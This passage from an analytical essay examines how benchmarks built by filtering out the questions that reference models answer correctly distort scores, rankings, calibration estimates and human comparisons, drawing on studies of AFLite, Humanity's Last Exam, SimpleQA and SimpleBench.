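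Pairwise correlations between models don't determine how many items an entire panel fails. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some problems may be hard for every model in a way that pairwise correlations don't capture. Wrong gold answers among the 17 would also raise the number of shared failures.

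Question format also matters. Chen put 79 GPQA Diamond questions to the same models with and without the answer options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed the same 10 questions. A strict panel filter would therefore have kept 10 open-ended questions but no multiple-choice ones.

### Eighteen reference models, four datasets

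Phang and colleagues directly tested how changing the reference model affects a ranking. They used four datasets and 18 models, from small versions of BERT to large versions of its successor DeBERTa. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference with three possible labels, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

AFLite removes the test items whose labels simple classifiers can usually predict from the reference model's numerical representation of them. Phang and colleagues obtained this representation by training the reference model on a small part of the training data. They fitted the classifiers only to training examples. Each round also removed a limited number of the most predictable training examples, and the process stopped when too few predictable ones were left. An ordinary failure filter instead selects items by whether the reference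 model answers them correctly.

Phang and colleagues then trained all 18 models separately on the full training data and scored each one on every filtered test set. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Filtering with stronger reference models generally lowered scores for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filter.

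The weakest models were a mild exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb and fail items that break them. A weak filter keeps those items, but a strong filter can predict their answers and removes them.

The order of the models changed with the filter, even when Phang and colleagues excluded models that shared a base with the filter. The changes were greatest on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues consider two explanations. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or the scores may be so close to chance that small random differences decide the order.

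Scores on the unfiltered tests suggest that chance played a large part in the ranking changes. The seven best models on MNLI scored between 89.1% and 90.8%, so small changes in score could reorder them. The same seven models were further apart on Cosmos QA, ranging from 74.4% to 87.6%, and their rankings changed less.

When Phang and colleagues scored each model on the set filtered with its own base model, nearly all of them fell several places in the ranking and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random changes would have moved at least some models up.

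Filtering with stronger reference models also kept more disputed items. Five crowdworkers labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and at least three had to agree on the gold label. Agreement was consistently high on the items AFLite removed in its first round, but among the items it kept, agreement fell as the reference model became stronger. Rankings on the filtered sets therefore depend heavily on labels people disagreed about.

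Phang and colleagues saw the same signs in Adversarial NLI, whose items people wrote to fool a model. On the second and third rounds of collection, most models scored about as well as random guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the reference model for those rounds, scored markedly below chance. A model should score near chance on items that are merely hard, so a score below chance suggests that the items were selected against that model. However, only two of the reference models in the human-written benchmarks were among the 18, which is too few to estimate the usual size of the penalty.

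### Do these results apply to current models?

The models in that study had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and researchers trained them separately for each task. Current frontier models are general-purpose, and benchmark builders filter on their written answers rather than their internal representations. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with frontier models.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, come closest to testing whether rankings hold on such benchmarks. They ran AFLite on the 790 questions of the current two-option version of TruthfulQA and compared the ranking of 14 open-weight models before and after. When AFLite kept 476 questions, the rank correlation with the full test averaged 0.95, almost the same as for random sets of 476 questions.

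This result is reassuring but only a partial test. The filter used representations from a separate text-embedding model, so none of the 14 ranked models had a special disadvantage. It also kept 60% of the questions, a much milder cut than in many hard benchmarks. The models ranged from distilgpt2, a very small model from the GPT-2 era, to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Rankings are easier to preserve among models that far apart than among five frontier models within a few points of one another.

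The legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* are less reassuring. The filter had made the answer options useless to Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.6 could still exploit them. Most of the 13 models tested scored little higher than their bias toward certain answer letters would explain. If the builders had tested only models of Haiku's strength, they would have concluded that the options could not be exploited.

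A benchmark builder can check a ranking by filtering the same pool separately with different reference models. Averaging each model's scores over the sets filtered by other models would remove the direct penalty for being the filter. Models from a heavily represented family might still be at a disadvantage, because related models would have filtered more of the sets.

### SimpleQA's check on Claude

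Wei and colleagues made a smaller check of this kind. Because they had selected the SimpleQA questions against OpenAI's models, they also tested four Claude models from Anthropic. The table shows the two best Claude models and two OpenAI models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
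| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the questions are probably difficult for frontier models generally. The scores do rule out the worst case, in which the questions were hard only because of quirks in GPT-4 and were easy for other companies' models.

How much of the difficulty came from the filter can't be determined from these scores. Claude may have scored low because its errors overlap with GPT-4's, or because questions about obscure awards and television stations are hard for it even without the filter. Testing Claude on the questions that the filter rejected would separate the two explanations. If it also scored about 30% on those, the filter would have made little difference to its score.

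The ranking also depends on how unanswered questions are counted. GPT-4o has more correct answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude is right more often when it answers. Claude's advantage on that measure could come partly from the filter, which required at least one false answer from an OpenAI model, and partly from Claude skipping the questions it was least sure about. SimpleQA's combined F-score puts GPT-4o ahead by 38.4 to 35.0, a much smaller gap than the one in correct answers. The later changes in SimpleQA Verified also moved some models up and others down.

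### Humanity's Last Exam from 2.7% to 40%

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen about 15-fold since GPT-4o. The first four figures below are for the full exam. The others come from the HLE-Verified audit and cover the original versions of the text-only questions, so the two groups aren't exactly comparable.

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
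| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 40.4% |

GPT-5 scores higher than o1 both because it is more able and because it was not used to filter the items. Chen's correlations give a rough idea of how large the second effect could be. If the correlation is 0.80 between a model's own runs and 0.42 between similar models, an equally able model that was not used in the filter would score 2.9 times as high as the reference model does on a fresh run. Such a model would score 23% where o1 scores 8.0%, which is close to GPT-5's score.

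This estimate is probably too high for the exam. Six models had to fail each text question, which also removed many questions that an outside model would have passed. Chen's correlations also come from different tasks. But the calculation still makes the tripling from o1 to GPT-5 weaker evidence of progress than it first appears.

Comparisons between later models avoid this problem, because none of them took part in the filter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions under the same procedure. The seven models in the audit scored between 19.9% and 40.4%, so being new to the filter is not enough to reach 40%. Four of the six models that filtered the text questions came from OpenAI, so the filter might still slightly lower the scores of OpenAI's later models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 had the two lowest scores in the audit, even though neither company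 had a model in the filter.

Leaked questions could still explain some of the later gains. The public questions have been available since early 2025, and a model may have seen them with their answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested the effect of leaks on other benchmarks by giving four models that had not yet gone through chat training zero credit for every leaked example. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from an average of 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place to last, while Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.3 points. Zero credit is a harsh correction, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but this can hardly explain the whole difference between the two models' drops.

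Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions, and a much better score on the public ones would suggest that a model had memorised them. The wrong gold answers offer another test, because a model that has memorised the answer key will reproduce mistakes it would be very unlikely to make by itself. The auditors could look for these mistakes on the questions where they changed only the answer.

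A fair comparison also requires the same tools and reasoning time. A model with a search engine can look up facts that the reference models had to remember, and it may find the published answers. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested models at several reasoning settings on 820 problems that combine different kinds of everyday reasoning. Changing one model's setting sometimes made as much difference as switching to a neighbouring model family on the leaderboard.

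Luck also adds a little to the best score at any given time. Across 14 benchmarks, *SOTA or Luck?* puts the correction for the top-ranked model at 0.09 to 3.86 points. That is far too small to explain a rise to 40%, but it could change which of two close models ranks first.

The exam still isn't easy for most models. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and report that most of them answered most of its multiple-choice questions incorrectly.

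### Separating skill from difficulty

Two models' raw scores are hard to compare if they took different items, which happens when one benchmark went through a strict filter and another didn't. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the skill of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each item. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

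P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − h)))

Here s is the skill of the person or model, h is the difficulty of the item and γ is its discrimination. When skill equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. If skill is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73% with γ = 1 and 88% with γ = 2. If γ is 0, everyone has a 50% chance, so the item can't be used to measure skill. A program finds the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

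Suppose one model scores 30% on items with difficulty 2 and another scores 70% on items with difficulty 0, with γ = 1 for both. The first model's skill is 2 + ln(0.3/0.7), or 1.15, and the second's is 0 + ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the model with the lower score is more skilled. The comparison only works if some models have been tested on both sets of items, because otherwise nothing puts the two difficulties on the same scale.

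Patel and colleagues fitted a version of this model to GIM that also allows for partial credit and for how lenient each judge model is. It corrected one misleading comparison. At GPT-5.4's highest reasoning setting, 2.3% of attempts failed for technical reasons. Counting those attempts as zeros ranked that setting below the next-highest one, while treating them as missing ranked it above. Leaving them out is fair if the failures were technical, but it overstates GPT-5.4's ability if the model sometimes ran out of room because a problem was too hard. Most comparisons hardly changed, and Patel and colleagues say the method doesn't create a different ranking.

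The theory also helps explain why filtering can reverse a ranking. In the two-parameter model, a more skilled model has a better chance on every item with positive discrimination. Its expected score is therefore higher on any set of such items, as long as the builder didn't use the answers of the models being compared to choose them. So difficulty alone can't explain the reversal of B and C at the start of this section. The reversal could be chance, since their scores on the 20 kept items differ by only two answers. Otherwise, B must share weaknesses with A that a single number for skill doesn't capture.

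The reference model needs separate treatment because the builder chose the items based on its answers. A fit that includes the failures used for filtering will underestimate that model's skill and overestimate the items' difficulty. The builder can avoid this by estimating difficulty from the whole pool, or from models not used for filtering.

### AdvScore: hard for models or just badly written?

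A question that every model fails may be hard or ambiguous. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use human answers to tell the difference. They compare "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, with "Who founded Tbilisi?" The two questions might have the same success rate, but more knowledgeable people will do better on the second, while the result on the first depends on which Georgia the answer key refers to. Item response theory would give the ambiguous question a discrimination near zero.

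Their measure, AdvScore, starts with the two-parameter model, fitted to people and language models together. For each question, they calculate the chance that a skilled person answers correctly and subtract the chance for a skilled model. "Skilled" here means the average skill of those who are above average in their own group. With m as this margin, the score is

AdvScore = m / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

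The term δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people, and more variation lowers the score. The term κ raises the score for questions that discriminate well. Sung and colleagues calculate κ from an area under a curve, and in this model κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

If a skilled person has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and a skilled model has a 50% chance, the margin is 0.30. With δ at 0.10 and κ at 0.63, the question scores 0.44. A question with a wrong gold answer would normally score close to zero, since skilled people fail it too.

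The discount for expert disagreement is less useful than it sounds. Sung and colleagues calculate δ from the chances the fitted model predicts, not from the answers themselves. For a question with no discrimination, those chances are all 50%, so δ is zero and the question gets no discount. It still gets a low score, but only because its margin is also zero. A sound, sharply discriminating question, however, can get a large discount if its difficulty falls in the middle of the experts' range.

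Sung and colleagues used ten language models and thousands of human answers to compare the AdvScores of four adversarial benchmarks. Their own benchmark, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31, partly because they had rewarded its writers for questions with a high AdvScore. TrickMe, an earlier set of questions written to fool models, scored 0.13. The fact-checking set FM2 scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, which needs two steps of reasoning, scored −0.21. A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but lost much of its margin by 2024 as newer models joined the comparison.

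Filtering for failures would have turned up plenty of items in all four benchmarks, since every model fails some items. The human answers show whether people can do what the models can't, but only if those people know the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a chemist who fails an algebraic geometry question provides almost no evidence about its gold answer, so a useful comparison would need several specialists in each field.

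## What can be inferred about general ability

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark built from a model's failures can measure ability at all. In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls the method "unfixably broken" for this purpose, arguing that the resulting test sets show neither how good a model is nor which of two models is better. Bowman still recommends the method for other purposes, such as collecting training data and studying how models behave.

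Any model, however good, scores zero on a test made of its own errors, so that score doesn't measure its general ability.

Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that one could also build such a test for a person. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. They also cite a finding that about 20% of examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 items would contain about 200 ambiguous ones. A careful annotator who took the minority view on a quarter of these would score zero on a test made of those 50 items.

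The reference model's score is uninformative because the items were selected from its own failures. Held-out models' scores can be more informative. If a held-out model passes 90% of the items, it can evidently do them, however the builder chose them. A low score is harder to interpret, because weakness is only one of its possible causes. Bowman's conclusion that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless" as measures of capability is therefore true of the reference model but too strong for held-out models, especially when they score high.

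The claim about relative performance rests on the unstable rankings described in the previous section, and the evidence for current frontier models is thin.

### Skills that disappear from the test

Bowman and Dahl consider a benchmark valid if a clear improvement on it carries over to any other reasonable test of the same task. Its items therefore have to cover the range of language the task involves and all the skills it needs, and be free of accidental clues that let a weak model score well. Bowman and Dahl accept that a failure filter can help remove such clues, but it tends to make coverage worse.

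Suppose the invented date test had started with 500 questions about notice periods and 500 about visas. The reference model passes every notice-period question and fails 200 of the visa questions, so the benchmark consists of those 200. A new model passes 100 of them, all 300 of the other visa questions, and 250 of the notice-period questions. The new model scores 50% on the benchmark and the reference model scores zero, but on the full pool the new model scores 65% and the reference model 80%.

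A developer could even aim for this result. Bowman and Dahl suggest that one could train a new model on data the reference model never saw, so that the two make different mistakes.

Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, accept that this is a risk. They recommend testing models on every earlier round of collection and on any good fixed test sets, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. They would also mix in questions that nobody wrote to fool a model. These tests would expose the new model's trouble with notice periods. But the evidence about overall ability would come mostly from the broader questions, which is close to what Bowman and Dahl wanted.

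Broad tests also have gaps. Bowman and Dahl note that questions from a product's users reflect what those users think the product can do. Experts tend to write about phenomena they already study, and crowdworkers often write easy, repetitive items. Bowman recommends deciding which phenomena and subjects matter, paying careful people to collect a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly, even if the result is small. Adversarial collection can help with the first step by revealing phenomena to include. This is good advice for a well-defined task such as reading comprehension, but it is harder to follow for academic knowledge because there is no agreed population of expert questions to sample.

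### What the defenders can show

Supporters argue that these benchmarks expose real failures. Dynabench had people confirm the errors, and its hate-speech project gives some evidence that the errors mattered. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote posts that a classifier would misjudge, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round. The final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models originally tested on it. If the failures had been quirks of one model, training on them would probably not have helped so much on a test built separately. Some of the gain may have come simply from having more carefully labelled data.

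Another argument is that hard items leave room to measure progress. Humanity's Last Exam has provided that room, as its organisers wanted. Models that all score above 90% on MMLU differ by 20 points on the exam, and most of them were not used to filter its questions. However, the models have improved at this particular mix of questions, which depends on what older models could not answer.

Builders can also renew these benchmarks. Dynabench can start another round when models catch up. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes a second private set, drawn from thousands of late submissions to Humanity's Last Exam, in addition to the planned HLE-Rolling. Renewal helps against saturation and leaked answers. But a new round filtered with stronger models is a different test, so a score of 30% doesn't mean the same thing on both rounds. Kiela and colleagues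 reply that translation researchers already accept that scores from the field's 2014 and 2016 competitions are not comparable. Such scores can still identify the best system each year, but they can't be used to graph ability over time unless some models are tested on both rounds.

To address a benchmark's dependence on its reference model, Kiela and colleagues propose using several models with different designs. They assume that together these models will be close enough to future ones, but acknowledge that they have no guarantee of this.

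The two sides come closest to agreeing on a different measure, which is how often people succeed when they try to make a model fail. Kiela and colleagues divide the number of confirmed errors by the number of examples written, including those the model got right. The rate was 33% for natural language inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. Bowman and Dahl support competitions that compare systems by how difficult it is to collect valid failures for each.

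The rate of confirmed errors per draft falls as a model improves and, unlike the score on a failure-filtered test, isn't zero by design. To compare two models fairly, an organiser would assign writers to them at random and give every writer the same amount of time. If 1,000 drafts per model produced 300 confirmed errors for one and 150 for the other, the second would be harder to fool. The rate would still be weak evidence about ordinary use, since most users aren't trying to cause mistakes.

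### Which claim needs which evidence

Much of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. A single benchmark result can support some of them and leave others open.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can fail this question | One item with a confirmed gold answer |
| It usually fails this question | Several fresh runs on the item |
| Failures like this are common | The kept share, and a pool that resembles the questions of interest |
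| The model is weak at a subject | Items that cover the subject, including the parts the model does well |
| People do better | People tested on the same items, which nobody chose because people could answer them |
| The model lacks general ability | Poor results on many kinds of task, each with adequate coverage |

The library question is enough to support the first claim, because a model that answers 26 December has made a mistake however many questions the builder looked at to find it.

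Any claim about how often a model fails has to account for the rest of the item pool, using one of the methods described earlier. A claim about a particular subject also requires enough items in that subject, and an average can hide a shortage of them. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. A model that scores 60% in mathematics and 20% elsewhere gets about 36% overall, the same as a model that scores 30% in mathematics and 40% elsewhere, so the totals would not help a chemist choose between them.

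The subject scores are imprecise because the exam's 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, an average of fewer than 25 each. A score of 50% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The questions within each subject also went through the filter, so the chemistry questions, for example, leave out any chemistry that earlier models had mastered.

Selecting questions that models fail can also make the models look overconfident. The organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answers, found calibration errors above 70% for most models, and concluded that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. But suppose a model says it is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If a builder keeps only the 200 questions it failed and the model repeats its answers, it is still 80% confident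 but always wrong, and its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) kept questions that its reference models failed, which probably accounts for part of the calibration error of two of those models, 89% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1. Filtering can't fully explain the errors, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was not used in the filter and still had an error of 72%. Wrong gold answers also contribute, as the HLE-Verified audit found. Showing that models are overconfident in general would require comparing their stated confidence with their accuracy on unfiltered questions.

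### From an exam to general ability

General ability means being able to do many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not alone suggest that a model could do research independently or had general intelligence. A low score should be read just as cautiously, since it can't rule out general ability if the exam is too narrow for a high score to establish it.

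In Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist who contributed a question, calls doing well on the exam a necessary but not sufficient condition for true intelligence. It can't be necessary in any ordinary sense, because almost every intelligent person would fail an exam that covers Palmyrene inscriptions, hummingbird anatomy and category theory.

In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Riemer and Peter (2026) correctly explain that the initial scores were low because of how the organisers chose the questions. They also argue that high scores show little either. They write that a bar exam predicts whether a person will be a competent lawyer, but for an AI system it measures only performance on the test.

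Riemer and Peter are right that the link between exam and job was established for people and may not hold for models. But by saying "only", they assume that the score measures nothing broader, and researchers can test that. If models with higher scores also do better on new legal work that nobody used to build the exam, the score measures something broader, and if they don't, Riemer and Peter are right about that exam.

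Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, describe the American standards for educational testing, under which developers try out items on a representative sample of test-takers and should show that the items measure the same thing before reporting a single total. They find that adversarial and automatically generated benchmarks largely lack well-founded validation, and they argue that builders should publish every model's result on every item. For a failure-filtered benchmark, the published results would have to include the discarded items, because results on the kept items can't show which skills the filter removed.

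### When the comparison is with people

A gap between people and models can also come from how the questions were selected. Suppose a person and a model each pass 80% of 1,000 questions and their errors are unrelated. The person alone will pass about 160 questions, and the model alone will pass about another 160. A benchmark made of the first group gives the person 100% and the model 0%, even though the person and the model are equally accurate on the full set. A benchmark made of the second group reverses the scores.

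Builders who want valid items often unintentionally select for items that people get right. Other people checked the labels in Adversarial NLI, so items that most people would get wrong had little chance of getting in. Kiela and colleagues nevertheless cite GPT-3's near-chance score there as evidence that models were still far from human performance. GPT-3 was certainly bad at those items, but its score on them doesn't measure how far it was from people on inference in general.

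These benchmarks often have no human score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no reported human score for most Dynabench tasks. One exception was a set of adversarial questions about images. Other people answered those questions and scored far higher than the models.

SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with trick questions, has a human baseline. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, non-specialists average 83.7%, and the best model, Claude Fable, scores 81.9%. The test has 213 questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, so the difference is about four questions.

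The human average of 83.7% comes from nine people who, according to Epoch AI, answered only some of the questions. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%, without accounting for which questions they saw. Claude Fable's score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the data don't establish that people still score higher on average. Some of the nine may well have scored lower than Claude Fable.

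The same nine-person baseline was good enough for an earlier comparison. When SimpleBench reported that o1-preview scored 41.7%, the gap with humans was 42 points, far too large to be explained by the small sample. Philip, the benchmark's author, once wrote that English speakers could score above 90%. Against a 90% baseline, Claude Fable would still be eight points behind. Whether models have caught up with humans now depends mainly on the human estimate, and testing a few hundred more people would be cheap.

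Even a precise estimate would still depend on how the questions were chosen. Epoch AI describes them as relatively easy for people and intended to challenge the models of the time, so a large initial gap between people and models was part of the design. The benchmark's website also makes a more modest claim, that models still get some basic questions wrong. A few valid items are enough to support that claim, and a model that fails 18% of the test has missed more than enough of them if the answer key is correct.

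### Who could sit Humanity's Last Exam?

A test that spans a hundred subjects has no obvious human baseline. One well-educated person would fail nearly all of it. A panel of specialists would do better, but their score would depend on how closely their expertise matched the questions. A mathematician from another field might fail the questions on modular representation theory that cesaregardito wrote, while someone who had written a thesis on the same theorems might pass them all. The closest match is the person who contributed the questions, who scores 100% because their answers are used as the answer key.

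The generalist's score would show how a model compares with one person, and the panel's score would show how it compares with a university. In a workable version of the comparison, contributors would answer one another's questions within a field, under a time limit and without seeing the answer key. With 300 randomly chosen questions, three people per question and an hour per answer, this would take 900 hours of expert time.

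The organisers' audits produced a rate of disagreement with the answer key, but the paper does not report how many questions the student auditors got right at first. There is therefore no measurement of human performance to support a contributor's description of the exam, in a Texas A&M press release (2026), as one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence.

Live Science nevertheless reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but gives no source. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) write that frontier models could answer only 10% of the questions on a recent benchmark, while human experts answered 90%, citing the journal article on Humanity's Last Exam.

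The article doesn't appear to support the human figure. Its results table lists only models, and the 90% in its abstract is the accuracy of models on MMLU. A human score of 90% would also be surprising, because the disputed gold answers would limit even perfect experts to about 85%. People could score higher only if they often made the same mistakes as the contributors.

The 10% is only roughly right. The models tested at the exam's release scored between 2.7% and 8.5%, but in the same table Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Perrett and colleagues use the 10% figure to argue that performance collapses when the answers aren't in a model's training data. They don't mention the failure filter, which would have produced low scores even if memorisation played no part.

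### Underclaiming

Bowman calls this kind of mistake underclaiming, which means stating or implying that the best systems are significantly less capable than they are. Exaggerated claims are also common, especially in company publicity. Bowman doesn't want less scrutiny of those, but attempts to correct them can end up understating what the systems can do.

Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited results from Adversarial NLI to support the claim that language models ignore negation. The benchmark can show that models misjudged some sentences containing "not". To show that a model ignores negation, one would have to find that it gives the same answer to ordinary sentences with and without it. Writers who discover that negation sometimes confuses a model will keep using it, so negation can be common among the failures even if the model usually handles it correctly.

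AFLite removes predictable items, whatever makes them predictable. It may remove an item because of a giveaway word, or because the reference model has represented the meaning well enough for a simple classifier to predict the answer. One would expect low scores on the remaining items in either case. Bender and colleagues (2021) described this kind of filtering as a careful removal of misleading clues, and cited the low scores that followed as evidence that language models understand nothing. They also make conceptual arguments about meaning, which these scores neither support nor weaken.

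Old results can also lead to underclaiming. In 2017, Jia and Liang found that adding a distracting sentence to a passage cut the score of a leading reading-comprehension system from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but later papers still cited the original result as a fact about current systems. Bowman looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

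Bowman's rule of thumb is that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. To follow it, Perrett and colleagues would have had to name the models from the exam's launch, mention GPT-5's higher score, and explain the filter. That would have taken two sentences, and the 10% would no longer have looked like evidence of memorisation.

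Bowman disputes that understatement is the safer error, even if it discourages companies from using unreliable systems. A company that can see a system working will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers who underestimate current systems will also prepare too late for stronger ones.

### Dismissing a real weakness

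Selecting items that a model gets wrong distorts its pass rate, but each wrong answer is still a real mistake. The fact that testers went looking for a failure is therefore not a good reason for a developer to dismiss it.

Rare mistakes can also matter. A model that receives 10 million requests a day and mishandles one in 10,000 will make 1,000 mistakes a day. For a system that screens threats or checks drug doses, a verified failure is worth investigating even when nobody knows how common it is.

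The main experiment by Perrett and colleagues is useful for this reason, despite the faulty citation in their introduction. They used a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, without seeing the data. They gave the same instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and collected 20 scripts. Three didn't run, and two others had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as the mid-ranked human teams, and none matched the best teams.

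The competition took place years before Codex 5.2 existed, so nobody chose this task because a model had failed it. People had also done the same task under the same instructions. The comparison therefore avoids the main problems of the 10% and 90% figures, but it covers only one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. The human teams presumably also tested their scripts before submitting them, whereas Perrett and colleagues scored each of the model's attempts untested. The result is good evidence that Codex 5.2's unchecked statistical code could go badly wrong, but weak evidence about what current models do when they can test their work.

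A tester can follow up a failure from a filtered benchmark in a similar way. For the library question, they could write 50 new questions in which a due date runs into two or more consecutive holidays, using different countries and years, and keep all of them however the model answers. Failing 40 would show that the model has a real weakness with consecutive holidays, while failing only two would suggest that the original mistake was genuine but unusual. Either result would be more informative than the score on the filtered test, because the tester wrote the questions before knowing which ones the model would fail.
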